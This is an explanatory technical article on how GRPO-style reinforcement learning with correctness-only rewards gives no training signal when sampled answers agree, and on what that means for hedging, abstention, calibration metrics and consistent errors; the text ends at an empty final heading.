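# How GRPO-style reinforcement learning affects the uncertainty a model expresses when its sampled answers agree

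## How does group-relative training work, and how does a model express uncertainty?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. For each training question, it samples several responses from the model, scores them, and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Developers use it mainly to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of such training.

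The same training can change how a model expresses uncertainty, including whether it hedges, attaches a fitting probability to its answer, or outputs "I don't know". GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so when all the samples for a question give the same answer, there is usually no difference to learn from, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Prompt, response, grader, reward

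A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates a response by sampling one token at a time. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities so that responses with a high reward become more common. When a program computes the reward by checking the answer, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tülu 3* (2024) introduced.

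In each round, the trainer gives the model a prompt, such as a competition problem, and the model generates a response, typically reasoning that ends in a final answer. A grader checks that answer and assigns a numerical reward. The grader can be a symbolic mathematics checker or a suite of unit tests for code (*Soft-SVeRL*, 2026). Earlier methods instead used a learned reward model, a second neural network that scored responses by imitating human preferences.

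The most common reward rule, used in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025), gives 1 to a response that contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong number and "I don't know" both earn 0. A reward with one value for a right answer and another for everything else is a correctness-only reward.

### The GRPO update

Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO. For each prompt the algorithm draws a group of G responses from the current model and collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It then computes an advantage for each response, which is the reward relative to the group:

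$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to keep it from being zero. Every token of response *i* gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

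Suppose two of eight responses get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the other six gets about −0.58. If one of those six is "I don't know", it gets the same advantage as a confident wrong answer. If all eight rewards were equal, the numerator of every advantage would be zero.

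Two further terms keep the update from going too far. The first, clipping, comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017). For each token, the trainer computes the ratio of its probability under the model being updated to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit in the direction the advantage favors, for example 20% above its starting value, moving it further does not improve the training objective. Clipping matters only when the trainer takes several update steps on one batch of samples, since the ratio is exactly one at the first step.

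The other term is an optional penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. Liu and colleagues drop it because, they argue, it was meant to keep the model where a learned reward model is still accurate, and a rule-based grader stays accurate however far the model moves. Many reasoning projects now omit the penalty, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Without it, GRPO's objective changes the model only through differences in graded reward.

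The original GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, scored 64 samples per question with a learned reward model rather than a 0/1 grader. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the pairing of GRPO with rule-based rewards famous. The contributor list in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits Junxiao Song with both proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. The formula with 0/1 rewards is still current, and *Structure Over Scale* (November 2026) states it in the same form.

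### Where the baseline comes from

A baseline is a quantity subtracted from the reward to make the gradient less noisy. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being evaluated, a condition that *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states. The main relatives of GRPO differ in how they get the baseline.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself, so Shao and colleagues used the group's mean reward instead. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) brought REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to language models. RLOO compares each sample's reward with the mean reward of the *other* samples for the same prompt. Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' variant, keeps the group mean but removes the division by the standard deviation. It also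 removes GRPO's division by response length, a division that softens the penalty on long wrong responses. In the example with two right answers out of eight, the advantages are as follows.

| Method | Baseline | Divides by standard deviation | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic's prediction | no | depends on critic | depends on critic |
| RLOO | mean of the other seven | no | 0.86 | −0.29 |
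| Dr. GRPO | mean of all eight | no | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | mean of all eight | yes | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks the independence condition because it includes the response's own reward. This is harmless because, as Bay and Yearick prove, the mean-centered reward is always (G−1)/G times the RLOO advantage (with eight responses, 0.75 is seven eighths of 0.86), and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for a constant factor. So standard-deviation normalization is the step that changes what GRPO optimizes, and its effect on confidence is a separate question.

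### Doubt that shows in the output and doubt that does not

Expressed uncertainty is the model's doubt that a reader can see in a single response. The model can abstain ("I don't know"), hedge ("probably", "I would guess"), or state its confidence as a number or label for the chance that the answer is right. It can also express uncertainty by giving a less specific answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as replies to a question about a date.

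Other signs of doubt don't appear in the text of an answer. An answer whose first token had a probability of only 0.3 looks the same as one whose first token had a probability of 0.99. Disagreement between samples is visible only to someone who asks more than once. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong. Each reply looks certain on its own. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that stated confidence has a practical advantage here, because it takes a single generation and no access to the model's internals.

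GRPO samples several answers to every prompt, so the trainer can measure how much the answers to each question disagree, but the standard algorithm uses only their rewards. For example, if a model gives eight wrong answers when asked for someone's birthday, all eight get a reward of zero, whether they are different dates or the same one.

A correctness-only reward also affects some expressions of uncertainty more directly than others. An abstention earns 0, so in any group that contains a right answer, training directly makes abstaining less likely. If the grader looks only at the final answer, "Probably 42" earns the same as "42", so training puts no direct pressure on the hedge or on a stated confidence. It can still affect them indirectly, because the advantage applies to every token of a response. In groups with both right and wrong answers, if hedges appear more often in the wrong responses,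 training makes them rarer along with the errors.

### Measuring confidence against results

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are correct. For example, about 80% of answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Three measures are standard, and the same ten answers can illustrate all of them. Five have a stated confidence of 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have a stated confidence of 0.6, and two of those are correct.

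**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the fraction right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. Zero is perfect.

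**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one; at 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right and four wrong answers, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with an average of 0.5 for confidences assigned at random.

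These metrics can disagree badly. Suppose the model had put 0.6, its overall accuracy, on all ten answers. The ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5, since the confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score would worsen to 0.24. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence helps in deciding which answer to trust, which is why Wang and colleagues also report AUROC.

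### Which rewards make honesty pay

The Brier score has a property that makes it suitable as a reward as well as a measure. Let *q* be the true probability that an answer is right and *c* the confidence that the model states. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on *c*, and the squared term is smallest at *c* = *q*, so only reporting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. This makes the rule strictly proper. With *q* = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0.

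A penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would fail this test. If an answer had a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and stating 1.0 only 0.30, so the model would score better by exaggerating its confidence. The logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome is also strictly proper, and Bereket and Leskovec (2025) use it as a training reward in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. A strictly proper score is best in expectation when the stated confidence matches the true probability, but that doesn't guarantee that gradient training will reach this match.

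Abstention needs a different kind of reward. A three-outcome reward pays +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering with probability *q* of being right then earns, on average,

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays exactly when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit this threshold to Chow (1970). A penalty of 1 puts it at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

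Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0.75 and wrong answers 0 is a rescaling of 1, 0 and −3. The two schemes are interchangeable under GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or change of scale.

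When λ is zero, the threshold is also zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. This is the core argument of both papers by Kalai and colleagues. They prove that under any grading that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to everything else, abstention is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

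They argue that models keep guessing because developers choose models and methods by benchmark accuracy. This is a claim about how the field behaves, and their proof does not establish it. GRPO with a correctness-only reward encourages guessing more directly, because the training signal itself favors it.

An experiment in the *Nature* paper uses agreement between samples and shows how large the conflict can be. Four frontier models each generated two responses to each of the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, and abstained if the same model judged the two inconsistent. Errors and accuracy both fell for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but its score with one point deducted per error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Kalai and colleagues also ran the models without the consistency check and stated the scoring in the prompt, with penalties equivalent to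 3 or 9 points per error. All four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

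## What does a model learn from a group whose answers all agree?

If the grader checks only correctness, the rewards of such a group teach the model nothing, however confidently it worded the shared answer.

### Why equal rewards give no gradient

Suppose all G responses earn the same reward *c*. The group's mean is then also *c*, so the numerator of every advantage is *c* − *c* = 0. The standard deviation is zero too, which would make the advantage 0/0, but the tiny constant in the denominator turns this into plain zero. Where there is no such constant, programmers set the advantage to zero by convention, as Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) do in *ExTra*. The reward gradient for prompt *x* is an average over the responses $y_i$, each weighted by its advantage:

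$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the model's current parameters θ, and moving the parameters in the direction of its gradient makes that response more likely. When every weight is zero, *g* is zero. He, Sun and colleagues call this advantage collapse in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), and Bay and Yearick call such a group silent.

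Dr. GRPO and RLOO also get no reward signal from such a group, because their centered rewards are zero too. A baseline from outside the group can give a nonzero advantage. If PPO's critic predicted a reward of 0.9, eight right answers would each have an advantage of about 0.1, and training would reinforce them slightly.

With 0/1 rewards, the converse also holds. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that all advantages are zero only when the number of right answers is 0 or G. The signal drops abruptly to zero when a group becomes unanimous. Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update for a group with *k* right answers is the difference between the average direction of the right responses and that of the wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a group of eight, this multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when only one answer is right, and zero when none are.

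### Agreeing answers and agreeing rewards

Under a correctness-only reward, a consistent grader always gives agreeing answers equal rewards, but equal rewards do not imply agreeing answers.

| Eight responses to one question | Rewards | Advantages | What a fitting reply would express |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer every time | all 1 | all 0 | high confidence |
| One wrong answer every time | all 0 | all 0 | doubt, though the samples show none |
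| Eight different wrong answers | all 0 | all 0 | doubt, which the samples do show |
| Eight abstentions | all 0 | all 0 | doubt, if the model really cannot answer |
| Four wrong answers, four abstentions | all 0 | all 0 | doubt, as in half the samples |

When every sampled answer is right, the model might still hedge needlessly in all of them, and the rewards wouldn't correct this. An error is hardest to notice when all the answers share it, because repeated sampling doesn't reveal it.

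In the third row's case, the trainer has evidence that it doesn't use. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight attempts at a programming-style problem that failed in different ways. Four used up their token budget without running the code interpreter. Another ran out after a single failed call, and the remaining three used the interpreter up to its limit and settled on a faulty algorithm. All eight received a reward of 0, so the gradient was zero.

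A group of eight abstentions gives no gradient under any reward that treats all abstentions alike, including the three-outcome reward. A model that always abstains on a question it could sometimes answer therefore gets no training signal to attempt an answer.

Agreeing answers can still earn different rewards if the grader also scores format, length, stated confidence or something else. Suppose eight responses give the same right answer, but one earns 0.99 instead of 1 for being slightly too long. Its advantage is about −2.6, almost the same as if it had been the only wrong answer, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference. A small reward term that would hardly matter in a mixed group therefore determines the whole update when the answers agree. A score for stated confidence could then affect the uncertainty the model learns to express, but so could an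 arbitrary preference for short responses.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a project on operations research problems, scores failures by their severity. This has a more limited effect because it restores a gradient when a group's failures differ in severity, but not when all responses are correct or fail equally badly.

### How often it happens

Let *p* be the chance that one sampled response is right. If the samples are independent, all G are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. These outcomes exclude each other, so with 0/1 rewards

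$$P(\text{zero-advantage group}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

A related quantity is the average spread of rewards within a group. With *k* right answers, the variance of the rewards is $\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)$. The average of *k*/G is *p*, and the average of its square is $p^2 + p(1-p)/G$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$E[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

For groups of eight, the two formulas give these values:

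| Chance of a right answer, *p* | Zero-advantage groups | Expected reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.079 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.042 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.009 |

The values for 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 are the same as for 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 because the formulas are symmetric in success and failure. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) derives the variance formula and calculates that, for groups of eight, most groups have zero advantage when *p* is below 0.083. By symmetry, the same is true above 0.917. In the paper's experiments with coding models, the share of groups with zero advantage reached 85% at the worst point of training. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each of these groups still takes as much compute to generate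 and grade as any other.

Putting a model's average accuracy into the formula gives far too low an estimate of the share of zero-advantage groups. If a model has a 99% chance of answering correctly on half of its training questions and a 1% chance on the other half, its average accuracy is 50%. The formula then gives 0.8%, but the actual share is 92%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that the estimate is never too high. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a similar gap in 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics problems. Between 65% and 67% of the groups had zero advantage, depending on the grader, while the average accuracy of about 25% would imply only 9% or 10%. Differences in question difficulty could explain the gap, though Xin notes that correlated grading errors may contribute.

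Several training projects have directly logged the share of groups whose answers all agree. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a run of 16,882 steps on the MATH dataset, and *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) counted such groups among 902 groups in a shorter mathematics run. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked at models learning to call software tools.

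| Source | Setting | Group size | Zero-advantage groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, mathematics | 8 | 28–45% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B, 215,608 mathematics problems, calculated from solve rates | 8 | 44% |
| *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* | 4-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 8 | 47.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | MATH training run | 8 | 58.8% |
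| Xin | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics, sampling without training | 8 | 65–67% |
| *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* | run of 200 updates | 4 | 69.3% |
| Liu, Qian and colleagues | two Qwen models, tool calling | – | about 80% |

The share depends heavily on how well the questions match the model's ability, so these figures don't rank the models. For example, He and colleagues deliberately trained on problems of intermediate difficulty. Graded rewards also lower the share. In Li, Lin and colleagues' *MR-IQA-2* (2026), where a model rates the quality of images and more accurate ratings get higher rewards, only 15.75% of 20,832 groups had equal rewards.

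Larger groups are less often all correct or all wrong. On Bay and Yearick's problems, the share of such groups falls from 59% with four samples to 32% with sixteen and 17% with 64. Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 of its logged attempts and 4.0% in none, so even a much larger group would rarely contain both correct and incorrect answers to those problems.

An ICML 2026 paper by He and colleagues turned the share into a monitoring statistic, the Advantage Collapse Rate, which is the fraction of groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation is below a threshold, typically one millionth. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the rate was 40%, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all right. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the average rate in the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.79 with final accuracy. The rate is therefore a useful early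 warning, but the correlation is weak evidence that zero-advantage groups cause low accuracy, because a weak model on hard problems would have many all-wrong groups and a poor final score anyway.

These statistics all count groups with equal rewards, so a group counted as all wrong may contain anything from one repeated wrong answer to eight different ones. They give an upper limit on how often agreeing answers stop the reward signal, but they don't show how often the shared answer is wrong.

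### Hedges and abstentions under a correctness-only grader

A typical mathematics grader compares only the final answer with the reference answer. Xin's pipeline takes the last boxed expression. If there is none, it looks for a phrase such as "the answer is", and failing that, it takes the last non-empty line. A hedge outside the box therefore doesn't affect the grade, and one inside the box can only lower it. A grader that requires an exact match would reject "about 42", for example.

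Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and seven are stated flatly while one opens with a clear warning that it is a guess. The warning makes that answer much less misleading, but all eight receive a reward of 0, so the model gets no push toward writing such warnings. Likewise, when all eight answers are right and one contains an unnecessary warning, the model gets no push away from writing it.

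Groups with both right and wrong answers don't reward hedging in itself either. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. If the same fraction of right and wrong responses contain a hedge, the advantages of the hedged responses therefore also sum to zero. There is a net push toward or away from hedging only if hedging correlates with correctness.

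Abstentions fare worse than hedges under a correctness-only reward, which *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes as standard for short factual questions. An abstention always earns the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can be negative or zero but never positive. Training therefore never reinforces abstentions, though it may make them more common indirectly, by making wrong answers less likely.

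The advantage is zero on questions that the model gets wrong every time, which is where abstaining would be most useful. In *TruthRL* (2025), training with a correctness-only reward quickly cut abstentions to almost zero. *KARL* (2026) also reports that such rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. Both results fit the arithmetic, since some groups make abstention less likely and none make it more likely.

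### Responses that never appear in the sample

GRPO can only reinforce responses it has sampled, so a better reward for abstaining does not help if the model never abstains during training. If a model abstains on a question 1% of the time, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one abstention is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 0.8%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models with a separate reward for answering "I don't know." On multiple-choice medical questions, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct went from never abstaining to always abstaining as that reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone failed to reduce false answers. The paper attributes this failure to the original model producing "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce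 it.

Evidence from a different task supports that explanation. In *Mem-π* (2026), a model learns when to give an agent a memory and when to output an abstention token instead. When the token's initial probability was about 50%, the abstention rate stabilized within about 100 training steps. When it was near zero, the rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the level of the run that started at 50%. Starting at 50% is easier with a dedicated token than with ordinary language, where a model can express doubt in many ways.

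### What can still change the model's behavior

Even when the reward gradient is zero, a KL penalty, if the trainer uses one, still pulls the model toward the reference model on these prompts. This may bring back the reference model's habits in expressing uncertainty, including hedges that earlier training removed, whether or not they were well placed. In Yu et al.'s run, the share of steps with only this pull rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. He et al. set the penalty to zero, so their runs had no such pull.

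Because all prompts share the same parameters, an update from a mixed group can also change how the model answers a prompt whose own group gave no gradient. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use this effect by training a model on a small subset of prompts, then comparing its success rate on every prompt with that of the original model. Of two prompts that start with the same success rate, one can move toward mixed groups and the other toward unanimous ones. Liu, Qian and colleagues also saw prompts move in and out of the zero-advantage state, though solved prompts were fairly stable. For most of training, a prompt whose responses were all correct in one epoch (one pass through the data) had more than an 80% chance of the same result in the next.

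Both of those projects measured correctness, not hedging, but the penalty on abstentions in mixed groups could spread in the same way to questions the model never gets right. That would help explain why abstention disappeared so completely in *TruthRL* and *KARL*. Training can also stall when it relies on a few mixed prompts. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, each repeated about 80 times, but did learn from 1,000. The paper suggests that most of the 30 had come to produce unanimous groups, such as eight acceptable refusals of a harmful request, but it did not report the share of zero-advantage groups.

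Grader noise has a stranger effect, because it creates a gradient where there should be none. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, considers a grader that wrongly fails each correct response with probability *q*, independently of the others. A group of G correct responses then has unequal rewards with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^G - q^G$$

In a group of eight, the chance of at least one grading error is 15% at an error rate of 2% and 57% at an error rate of 10%, assuming independent errors. If the grader marks one of eight correct responses wrong, that response gets an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others gets +0.35. (These values follow Sakib in using the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1; the version used earlier gives −2.65 and +0.38.) If that response happened to be the only hedged one, training would strongly discourage its hedge because of a grading mistake. Conversely,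 if all eight answers are wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake, training strongly reinforces that answer along with whatever confidence it expresses.

If such mistakes are random, their effects on wording largely cancel over many groups. Real grading errors are less random, and Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors on responses in the same group, partly because some forms of answer, such as square roots and intervals, are repeatedly misgraded. When a grader rejects all eight correct responses for the same reason, the group is scored all wrong instead of all right and still gives no gradient. A grader that rejects only one of the phrasings in a group, such as a hedge inside the answer box, is more worrying, because training would then push against that phrasing every time it appeared.

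## How often are agreeing answers wrong?

How often agreeing answers are wrong depends mainly on the task. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of a model's samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. In open-ended mathematics, agreement is a much better sign that an answer is right.

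### Why agreement usually signals a right answer

Majority voting, or self-consistency, means sampling several answers and returning the most common one. It works when the right answers agree and the wrong ones differ from each other. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its errors are spread over a dozen different answers, a large vote will almost always return the right answer. But if it makes the same error every time it is wrong, that error gets about 60% of the votes, and a large vote will almost never be right, which is worse than taking a single sample.

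Mathematics problems with free-form answers are closer to the scattered case. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) sampled eight answers per problem from each of eight open models on 1,171 problems. For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96. On four other benchmarks, two of them multiple-choice, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. Weighting the votes by other confidence signals did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

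After GRPO training, answers that agree are still more likely to be correct. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled four answers per problem from a GRPO-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. On problems where fewer than three answers agreed, the model's average accuracy was 21%, compared with about 50% over all problems.

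### Where it fails

Ding's data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who collected 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the majority answer was more likely to be right when more of the samples agreed. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was only 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark. The GPQA results include a smaller check on Claude models, which used 48 questions and ten samples each.

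| Model on GPQA Diamond | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Shared answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 36% |

Multiplying the two GPT-4.1 figures shows that 37% of its results were high-agreement errors. Since its majority answer was wrong 52% of the time, about seven in ten of its errors came with high agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest error rate among high-agreement answers, at 20%.

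These rates probably overstate the problem for GRPO. The GPT-4.1 models mostly answered without written reasoning, whereas GRPO usually trains models that reason first, so the 28% figure is the closest match. Some of GPQA's official answers also appear to be wrong. Finally, part of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content on only 35% of them.

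Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting raised the average accuracy of two small models on GPQA Diamond from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, but lowered their accuracy on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. Voting lowers accuracy on a question whenever the right answer turns up sometimes but a wrong one is more common. The average still rose because accuracy on a few questions increased by as much as 70 points.

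Agreeing answers can also be wrong when a question has a tempting wrong answer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about the findings of 40 published policy studies. The models were right only 39% of the time about a study in which fines for collecting children late from daycare made parents later. Voting over ten repetitions raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept giving the same wrong answers. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, was right 96% of the time, so newer models may get such questions wrong less often.

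### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted consistent errors on trivia and science questions. They called an error consistent only if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. They sampled at a fairly low temperature, 0.5, which makes answers more alike, so more random sampling would probably find fewer consistent errors.

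Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods detect each kind of error, including semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. The low score on consistent errors follows largely from their definition. Their samples all agree, while the samples for some right answers don't, so the method rates those right answers as more uncertain.

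Methods that don't use disagreement between samples also got worse on consistent errors, which is more informative than the decline in methods that do. One such method asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as its confidence. Its AUROC on consistent errors was between 0.53 and 0.75. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better, at 0.75 to 0.86. So the model often has some internal information that separates a consistent error from a right answer, even though its samples agree in both cases. In principle, training could teach the model to express that information, but the classifier's success doesn't show that it would.

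Another model can help too, since only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors were also consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. Ding found more overlap on multiple-choice questions. Of the 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed, they chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as chance would predict. The two results are compatible, because Ding looked only at questions both models missed, and each had three wrong options. Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

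### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually mixes up reasoning with differences in size and training data. Althoubi avoided this by using Qwen3 models at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem are the same:

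$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many of them are *a*. If a group has six wrong answers, with four the same and the other two both a different answer, the index is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. If all six are the same, it is 1. Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons.

| Benchmark | Answer format | 8B, reasoning off → on | 32B, reasoning off → on |
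|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | open | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | open | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| MATH-500 | open | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | ten options | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | four options | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |

A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the two modes fail on different sets of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which each mode gave at least two wrong answers. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

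The index gives a rough idea of how much the answers vary in a GRPO group where every answer is wrong. On AIME, two wrong answers from the reasoning mode match about a quarter of the time or less, so such a group usually contains several different answers. On GPQA, they match about three quarters of the time. These are averages over problems, so even on AIME a few problems may produce the same error every time.

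Reasoning also lowered the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. Consistent errors may therefore become a larger share of all errors without becoming more common. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO, because it compares two modes of a finished model rather than a model before and after training.

The wording of the responses gave little additional help in identifying wrong answers. Counts of expressions such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's responses on MATH-500 separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47 after Althoubi adjusted for response length. Longer responses contain more of these words and are more often wrong, so the counts added no information beyond length.

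### False consensus after training

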